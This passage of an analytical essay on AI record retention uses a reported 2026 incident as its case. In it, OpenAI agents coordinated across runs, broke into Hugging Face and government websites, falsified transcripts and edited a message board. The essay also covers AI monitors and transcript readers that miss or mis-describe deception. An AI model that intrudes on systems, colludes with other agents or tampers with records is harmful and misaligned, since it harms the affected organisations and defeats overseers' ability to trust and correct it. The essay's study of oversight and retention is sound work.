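The company also locked away the weights of the research model and related models. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything using them, but staff later found one more checkpoint in light use and shut it down on 29 July. A complete list of checkpoints and where each was running would have let staff shut it down six days earlier.

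### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company between late July and mid-August. The researchers took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to help them read.

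The investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. From these records, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. If the whole $400,000 had gone on reading transcripts, it would have come to about $300 per transcript, for three people with a short list of questions.

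The selection of transcripts affected what the researchers could find. For their first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search mostly finds agents that someone already suspects, and it can miss agents that read the message board and did something else. After the researchers pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI provided a further set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. It found these with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. The researchers say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. On the third, for example, they learned that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' joint project was an agent's name.

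The investigators also checked how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is small enough to rule out large gaps. The check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

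Some of the gaps arose when the agents' simulated computers reset and erased recent activity, and some transcripts seem to have ended early. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

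The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers too. The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the signs in May, the later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though the researchers say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

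### How far the researchers trusted the records

Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues' automated search missed at least one case, and they point out that sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no sign in a transcript.

OpenAI made its copy of the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. The researchers therefore also could not rule out that an agent had materially changed the board, though they thought it unlikely.

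The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their scope, so they did not assess its monitors. But their own work relied on much the same method, in which one AI model reads another's transcripts, and they found it often unreliable. Their AI readers missed a large amount of data in one analysis and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets in another. The readers' accounts also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent in the transcript. For example, one described an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

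The researchers believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but the investigation would not have been feasible in six days without AI readers. The model they used as a reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models under investigation. The researchers did not notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it if it had.

This matters beyond July, because OpenAI was soon relying on AI readers for a much larger archive.

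### Fifty petabytes at half a million dollars a day

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching its older records for similar behaviour. *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Guardian report, puts the archive at 50 petabytes and the cost of the search at more than $500,000 a day. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) gives the same figures. OpenAI calculated that one person reading the archive nonstop as plain text would need about 66 million years.

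The text of all the rollouts in the illustrative training run described earlier came to 80 terabytes. OpenAI's archive is 625 times that size, so it probably covers many runs and contains much besides text. The company is working back through it month by month, looking for cases in which models accessed and changed websites or used passwords and other credentials.

At the reported minimum of $500,000 a day, 100 days of the review would cost at least $50 million. If the review finished in that time, OpenAI would have paid about $1 million per petabyte, or $1 per gigabyte. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company expects the review to take months, and OpenAI plans to put more computing power into it, so the daily cost may rise.

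Reading the same records as they arrived would also have been expensive, so the delay doesn't account for all of this cost. But if a monitor had flagged an intrusion in June, OpenAI could have stopped the agents then.

Two Australian cases show how long a record may have to be kept before anyone needs it. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and notified the Australian authorities after another 30 days, on 10 September. In the other case, agents accessed non-public historical bushfire data through a New South Wales government website in June. OpenAI discovered this at least 91 days later, on 29 September. It then took 48 hours to review the case and informed the state government that week.

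The delay in New South Wales was almost entirely a delay in reading. In the Medicare case, more than a third of the total delay came after OpenAI had found the evidence. A company might need some of that time to work out what its agents had done and whom to tell, but the later case suggests that a month was more than it needed. (The cases may have differed in difficulty, and OpenAI had presumably improved its procedure by then.)

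By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It says a notice does not mean that a system was compromised or that agents saw private information. Its policy is to notify even when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. The number of notices is therefore a poor measure of how many break-ins occurred.

An unfinished review also makes reassuring statements hard to interpret. In its post on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that its review had so far found no other activity of that severity or scale. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) later reported cases that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of them as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The earlier statement may have been accurate about the records OpenAI had read, but to judge how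 reassuring it was, readers would have needed to know what share of the archive those records made up.

### What outsiders could find in public

Asymmetric Security and the AI research firm Transluce found some of the agents' activity without OpenAI's records, using traces the agents had left in public. Many websites keep such traces for their own reasons. A wiki, for instance, usually publishes every edit with its time and the account that made it.

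In *What Also Happened*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a New York Times article about incidents involving three US government bodies. Researchers at Transluce said that OpenAI's technology had tried and failed to break into the Education Department's website to get data from its civil rights office. According to the article, agents also took data from the website of the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, and posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on an online forum. OpenAI confirmed the Commerce and SEC incidents but said it was still investigating the Education Department one.

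Public traces can show that something happened on a page and roughly when. They are much less useful once an agent signs in somewhere. If it opens a private account on a file-sharing service, only the service and the account holder can see the files and the history of who read them. An outsider might find a public link to the account but not its contents. Temporary mailboxes leave even less evidence, because the service deletes the messages after a short time. If an agent used one to receive a confirmation code or a file, a month later the message might be unrecoverable, even by the service. The best remaining evidence would be the agent's transcript, if the developer had kept it and it included what the agent read.

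Attribution is a separate problem, because a message on a public page doesn't show which company's model wrote it, and its style is weak evidence. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, could say only that it believed OpenAI had operated the agents that made unapproved edits to its wikis. In a related report, Bot Mutiny adds that the same agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. To confirm who made an edit, someone has to match its time and content to an entry in the developer's logs, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their credentials. Outsiders have attributed cases such as the Education Department's, but the one company that could check has not confirmed them.

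Outsiders can still force a check. In the case of the wiki that agents used as a message board, OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. If the employees were right about the timing, the company did not need to search 50 petabytes to find this case.

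### OpenAI's response and the California subpoena

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement also covers all other work with tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

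This reverses the default that applied on 27 June. The responders had a real alert, understood much of what had caused it, and let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as serious enough, they would have needed evidence that nothing was wrong before letting the test continue. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs. The list will also name the teams that must take part and who can stop a run or approve its restart. A team that saw agents exchanging notes in training would then have somewhere to report it.

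OpenAI has been more cautious about telling the public. After the wiki case, it argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It gives each affected organisation the facts, lets that organisation decide whether to publish them, and publishes anonymised summaries. Mackenzie Arnold, whom Mowshowitz cites, objects that incident reporting in other fields, including cybersecurity, does not leave this decision to the victim. Victims may have reasons for silence unrelated to the public interest, and a company could give them further reasons. There is a case for delaying publication while an organisation repairs a weakness, but only for a fixed period. Outside researchers also cannot compare an anonymised summary with the traces they have found.

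California has opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. Investigators can use a subpoena to demand records that neither the public traces nor the METR and Redwood assessment covered, such as messages from the team that noticed the agents in May, or anything the on-call staff wrote on 27 June to explain their advice. Most of these records would be in emails and chats. If nobody wrote the reasons down, investigators will have to rely on interviews.

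### Records missing, unread and not passed on

Before 19 July, most of the damage happened because people at OpenAI did not pass on information they already had. The internal team had seen the agents' notes in late May, and the June responders had identified the message board. Later, employees reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it, and OpenAI had known about the Medicare portal for a month before it told Australia. In each case, OpenAI needed a rule about whom to tell and someone with the authority to act, and more logging would not have helped.

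Other records went unread, including the transcripts of 8 to 13 July, probably the notes in the storage that responders had preserved on 5 July, and the evidence of the June intrusions in Australia. AI monitors can do much of this reading, but they make mistakes, and OpenAI will have to choose which alerts a person should review. Keeping the records was still worthwhile, because OpenAI could not have notified New South Wales in October if it had deleted its June transcripts after 90 days.

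Fewer records are known to be missing. They include the activity lost when simulated computers reset, the times of most individual actions, and the contents of accounts and mailboxes that belonged to other services. More records are probably missing than are known, because investigators usually learn that a record is missing only when another record refers to it. For example, they would not count an agent that used no message board, left no public trace and lost its transcript in a reset.

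While one company leaves a record unread, others may also delete their own records of the same event. If a website operator keeps access logs for 90 days, its record of an agent's visit on 30 June would be gone by 29 September, the day OpenAI found the New South Wales case. The operator would then have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent had done.

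## Reasons not to keep everything and how to set retention periods

Website operators that delete their access logs after 90 days usually have good reasons, and AI developers have much the same ones. Old records can expose private information, attract thieves, cost money and help the other side in a lawsuit. These reasons apply to different records.

### Personal data

Training sets gathered from the internet contain names, addresses and details of illnesses from people who never expected a company to store them. Conversations with users can be even more personal, and an agent with access to someone's email also reads messages from people who have never used the product. Deleting the data protects all these people better than any access rule, because it doesn't depend on staff staying honest or on a future owner keeping the company's promises.

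Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than it needs for the purpose behind its collection or use. The regulation sets no fixed period, so each company has to justify its own, and the chance that the data might be useful someday is not a justification. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes retention by an AI provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR and the separate rules for health and financial records.

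But finding the cause of a safety fault can be a legitimate purpose if the company defines it beforehand, sets a retention period and keeps the data out of other uses. The regulation also doesn't cover truly anonymous data. Privacy is a strong reason not to keep scraped training data and customers' conversations, but a much weaker reason not to keep rollouts and tests with invented tasks. Tests in which an agent got into a real system are the difficult exceptions, because their transcripts may contain strangers' data and are also the ones investigators need most.

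Companies can redact some of this automatically. OpenAI has built a model that finds names, contact details, private dates, account numbers and passwords in text. But such filters make mistakes. If a million transcripts each contain three private details and a filter finds 99% of those details, it misses 30,000.

Redaction can also destroy evidence. If an agent stole a password, investigators may need to know whether the same password appears in another run. The company can replace each password with a consistent label, such as "password 17", and keep the list matching labels to passwords separately for a shorter time. Storing a hash instead is risky for short items such as phone numbers, because a computer can quickly hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

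### Theft

An archive puts many things worth stealing in one place. Checkpoints are probably the most dangerous, because each is another copy of the weights to guard, and one from before safety training may answer requests that the released model refuses. Test records can include working software exploits and prompts that get past the company's filters. A competitor could use the rollouts to learn how the company trains its models.

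Some people with access are not employees. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, and used the models outside their assigned work. This access route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. The contractors got access to models, not an archive, but a similar flaw in an archive would expose years of material at once.

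All this is a good reason to delete most checkpoints. A company that replaces hourly copies with a small selection has far fewer sets of weights to guard and loses relatively little evidence. It is a weaker reason to delete hazardous transcripts, because anyone who can question the model without its filters could probably get similar answers again. The company could delete the working copies of those transcripts and keep one encrypted copy offline that requires two people's keys to open.

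Encryption makes deletion easier too. Backups may leave copies of a record in several places, some of them forgotten. If each record has its own key, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable. Destroying the key also makes a mistaken deletion permanent, so it should require the same approvals as deleting the file.

### Storage and searching

At $20 per terabyte per month, which is close to ordinary cloud prices, storing the text of all the rollouts in the illustrative training run would cost $1,600 a month, or $192,000 over ten years. Storing a full checkpoint for every hour of the same run would cost about $600,000 a month. So a developer can reasonably cite cost as a reason to discard checkpoints, but hardly as a reason to discard text.

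Searching records costs much more than storing them. At the same price, OpenAI's 50-petabyte archive would cost about $1 million a month to store, roughly what the company reportedly spends on two days of searching it. Staff can leave an archive unread until they have a question, but the company may have to search it when a court or regulator asks, and lawyers may then have to read the results. Courts limit such demands to what is proportionate, and good labels reduce the work, but a company that expects many lawsuits still has a financial reason to keep less text.

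### Records as evidence against the company

Keeping everything can put a careful company in a worse position than a careless one. For example, an engineer might write "I don't think this model is safe to release", and colleagues might investigate and find the worry unfounded. Three years later, a lawyer could read the first message to a jury. A company that looked hard for problems may have 50 such messages, while one that never looked has none.

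Employees who notice this may write "call me" instead of describing what they saw, sometimes on a lawyer's advice. The company then has no record of the concern, which usually reaches only one or two people. Nobody can forward it to the on-call team or connect it with an alert six weeks later. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's warnings were failing to reach the people who needed them even with written records. It is hard to know how often fear of lawsuits keeps AI company staff quiet, because nobody can count the messages they decided not to write.

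Published admissions carry a similar risk. In August 2026 Anthropic corrected its February risk report, which, according to The Next Web, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company changed its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. A plaintiff could quote the correction against Anthropic, but without it readers would still be relying on the wrong assessment.

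Deletion also protects a company less than its lawyers might hope. The recipient of a damaging message may have kept a copy, as may an outside evaluator or an employee who has since joined a competitor. To defend itself, the company would then need the follow-up showing that the worry was unfounded, which it may have deleted. If managers knowingly released something dangerous, the public has good reason to want the evidence preserved.

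### Privilege, safe harbours and penalties

Legal privilege in the United States protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, so a company can ask frankly whether it is liable for something. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a test transcript doesn't become privileged because an engineer emailed it to a lawyer. Judging by the ruling on OpenAI's Slack messages, copying a lawyer into every discussion doesn't help much either.

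Legal privilege is also a poor way to encourage warnings about safety. A company can lose privilege over a document by sharing it with outsiders, so it has a reason to withhold a frank report from its auditors. If staff send every concern through the legal department, the engineers who could fix a problem may never learn of it.

A limited safe harbour would protect certain statements from certain uses if conditions were met. Other industries have versions of this. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event was an accident or a crime. A 2005 US law keeps hospitals' analyses of their own errors out of most lawsuits if the hospitals prepared them for a registered safety organisation, but courts can still obtain the patient's medical record.

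The health law is the closer model for AI because it separates the analysis from the original record. A similar rule could prevent plaintiffs from using an employee's written concern to prove negligence if the company kept the transcripts, reported the incident on time and recorded what it did about the concern. But a written warning may be the best proof that managers knew about a danger, so a rule broad enough to reassure every company lawyer would also protect managers who ignored the warning.

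One compromise would be to protect staff who put concerns in writing from discipline and personal liability, while letting a court examine how the company responded. Staff would have less to fear, but the company's lawyers might still ask them to raise concerns by phone instead.

A fine may be too small to deter a company from deleting damaging records. If a record would cost a company $50 million in a lawsuit and the fine for deleting it is $1 million, the company gains by deleting it, even if it is certain to be caught. A stronger rule would have courts presume that a missing record was unfavourable to the company if the company had a legal duty to keep it. The penalty would then grow with the size of the case. Unlike Rule 37(e), this rule would not require the court to find intent.

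This would work well for automatic logs, because software writes them regardless of what people fear. It would do little to preserve people's concerns, because a law against deleting messages can't easily punish people for never writing them. It is probably sensible to combine penalties for missing logs with a narrow safe harbour for what people write in good faith. The safe harbour should apply only if the logs have survived. Otherwise, a company could keep its own account of events and delete the evidence against it.

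### The 2026 dispute over customer data

Anthropic and OpenAI had to weigh several of these objections in public in 2026, when they disagreed about retaining business customers' conversations with their most capable models. These conversations are deployment data, meaning what customers type into a released model and what it replies. Neither company's policy on them covers how long it keeps its rollouts, checkpoints or own test transcripts.

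In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping businesses' prompts and replies for 30 days when they used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they previously had zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so it is not enough to check each exchange and immediately discard it. In an August report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly bad for business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

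OpenAI agreed about the problem. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might suggest a planned attack.

Many customers refused the new rule, which was meant to preserve evidence of misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. The rule therefore kept the foundation from producing evidence about the model's abilities.

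In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep zero data retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related conversations while the text stays in storage the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more, for instance to appeal a decision.

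Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at the start of September and opened a public beta on 23 November. The 30-day requirement remains, but customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention until they can move to this system, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

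The two companies' positions are now fairly close. For customers without special terms, OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. To investigate a severe risk, it can notify a customer and then withdraw that customer's zero data retention for a particular model. Staff may then read conversations that OpenAI's software flags. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

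Neither company has explained why 30 days is the right retention period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued only for "a meaningful period of time" and has not said how long a span of logs its software analyzes at once. If an attacker waited five weeks between steps, the record of each step might be deleted before the next one occurred.

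### What a later investigator could see

| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts and replies | What the provider's staff can see | Where an investigator would have to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | The text, under restricted access | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's customer-held version | The customer, for 30 days | An alert and related metadata | Anthropic for the alert, then the customer |
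| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The category and severity of an alert | OpenAI for the alert, then the customer |
| Zero data retention alone | Nobody, unless the customer keeps its own copy | Results of automatic checks on single exchanges | The customer, if it kept anything |

Under the standard rule, an investigator can compare many customers' conversations in one place. Anthropic says that it logs each time a person reads the data and that the reader cannot change the log. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that flagged material can be kept for up to two years.

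With the customer-held version, an alert produces a file that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. It contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*), but no prompts or replies (Help Net Security, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026). The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. An investigator could therefore learn from Anthropic which transcripts to request, but would need the customer's cooperation or a court order to read them.

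Suppose a thief steals access keys from 20 customers and spreads an attack across their accounts. If Anthropic holds the text, investigators can cover all the accounts in one search, but if the customers hold it, investigators may have to contact all 20 before the text expires. If the attack triggers no alert and nobody notices it for 60 days, the text could be gone under every arrangement in the table, except what customers chose to keep.

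Having customers hold the data works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key was stolen, for example, wants to know what the thief did. The arrangement is a poor one if the customer is the culprit, because the customer then stores the evidence and its own staff review the alert. With a keyed hash, the provider would be able to detect later changes to a transcript but could not recover a deleted one.

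OpenAI is also testing what it calls private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its model processes them. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and verifiable software can improve safety and privacy together. They may well do so for detection, but an investigation months later still requires someone to have kept human-readable text.

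Moving the data to a customer's storage also shifts some of the legal risk to the customer. OpenAI said that the 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it never had their data. As of August, neither company had said whether someone suing it could obtain logs from a customer's storage. A provider without the keys has a good argument that it doesn't control those logs, but the person suing could still demand them from the customer.

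These designs make sense because the data belongs to customers, who have their own duties of confidentiality. That reason mostly doesn't apply to a developer's own training runs and tests, so an argument for a 30-day limit on customers' conversations doesn't by itself justify the same limit for the developer's rollouts.

### A default period that an incident extends

Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete activity logs for a default period and extending it if there is an incident. They would start with a longer period where an incident is more likely or would do more damage, even if nobody has reported one. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions, can buy things from users' accounts, or read material about weapons.

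Most records are then deleted on schedule, which addresses much of the privacy objection, and the few that matter are kept. But this works only if somebody notices the incident before the default period ends. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion and at least 91 to discover the one in New South Wales, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. The accidental grading that OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 went back to a model released the previous November. In each of these cases, a 30-day default would have expired before anyone could extend it.

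These delays are a minimum guide, because nobody can measure the delay for a problem that remains hidden or whose records are gone. Suppose that half of the problems still hidden come to light every six months. The share still hidden after *m* months is then 2^(−*m*/6), or 89% after one month, 25% after a year, 6% after two years and under 2% after three. Under this assumption, extending retention from one month to two years preserves the records for a large majority of cases, while extending it from three years to ten adds little. Records of human decisions are an exception, because lawsuits take so long.

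Extending a retention period should be much easier than shortening one, because a company can reverse an extension but not a deletion. Any security responder, safety researcher or lawyer could suspend deletion for 90 days without asking anyone. The suspension would cover the suspicious run and any others that used the same checkpoint, credential or internal service around the same time. Legal staff would then decide how much of the suspension to continue. The default retention period has to leave time for this, so a company that expects to need a week to suspend deletion should not set a default of ten days.

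### An illustrative retention schedule

The example schedule below sets retention periods based mainly on how late a problem might come to light. It does not state what any law requires, and a legal hold or a longer statutory period would override it. Security staff would carry out every deletion, with approval from the people listed in the last column.

| Class of record (illustrative) | Default period | Event that extends it | What staff may thin or redact | Who may approve deletion |
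|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, settings, seeds, reward functions and data lists | 10 years after the model's withdrawal | A newer model still depends on them | Passwords and keys | Legal and internal audit |
| Training data | 2 years after release | A dispute about sources, or suspected tampering | Personal data first; lists and hashes stay | Legal and privacy staff |
| Intermediate checkpoints | 1 year after release | Unexplained behaviour or a suspect machine | All but weekly weights and copies around changes | Research and safety leads |
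| Released and safety-tested weights | 5 years after withdrawal | An incident that investigators may need to recreate | Duplicate copies | Safety lead and legal |
| Training rollouts | 3 years | A grading error, or a newer model trained on them | Images and simulated computers after 1 year | Safety lead and internal audit |
| Test transcripts, tasks and scorers | 5 years after the model's withdrawal | A challenge to a published result | Hazardous text in working copies | Safety lead and legal |
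| Agents' tool and network logs | 2 years | An alert, or a report from outside | Bulky network contents after 90 days | Legal and internal audit |
| Approvals, objections and incident files | 10 years | An investigation or lawsuit | Objectors' names in widely shared copies | Legal and internal audit |
| Work email and chat | 2 years; 90 days for social channels | A safety concern that anyone marks | Private messages unrelated to work | Legal |
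| Customers' prompts and replies | 30 days | An alert or a complaint | Personal details that investigators do not need | Automatic; privacy staff after an extension |

The first class takes up almost no space, and people may have questions about it several models later because newer models can inherit habits from older ones. Training data gets a much shorter period because it contains other people's personal and copyrighted material. Two years should be enough for many disputes about its sources to emerge. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI 13 months after ChatGPT came out. The company would keep the lists and hashes for later disputes.

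Engineers are most likely to need intermediate checkpoints in the first year after release, when many people first use the model and report odd behaviour. Thinning them to one a week keeps the cost down. In the illustrative 90-day run, the 13 weekly copies of the weights would take 26 terabytes and cost about $520 a month. Released and tested versions are kept longer because an incident may occur at any time while customers are using the model, and investigators may need to recreate it.

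Keeping rollouts for three years allows for faults that the company can't yet detect, just as OpenAI once couldn't detect its grading errors. In the example, storing the text for all three years would cost less than $60,000. Test transcripts have a longer retention period because the company may keep citing a safety result until it withdraws the model, and someone may dispute the result after that. The five additional years match the period in the rule that New York dropped.

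A two-year retention period for tool and network logs is more than three times the longest delay in discovering any of the known incidents. That margin seems reasonable because those incidents were found through unusually thorough searches, and an ordinary company might take longer.

Records of decisions are kept for ten years because people often ask who knew what only once a dispute is well under way. OpenAI deleted its book datasets in 2022, and a court was still considering its reasons for doing so in January 2026. Keeping email and chat for two years is a compromise that covers most of the known delays. If someone marks a message as a safety concern, it goes into an incident file and is kept for ten years. Deleting social chat after 90 days should make people a little less nervous about the rest being kept.

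The 30-day period for customers' conversations is the hardest to defend on these grounds, because several of the known problems took longer than that to find. Deleting conversations after 30 days will destroy some evidence, but it protects the privacy of people who had no part in the incident. A company could reasonably choose 90 days for agents that can spend money or change other people's systems, which is the kind of exception Ezell and colleagues have in mind.

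All of these periods are guesses, and the company should revise them with experience. Whenever an investigator asks for a record that the company has already deleted, staff should note the class of record and how old it would have been. If this happens more than once or twice a year for the same class, the retention period for that class is too short.
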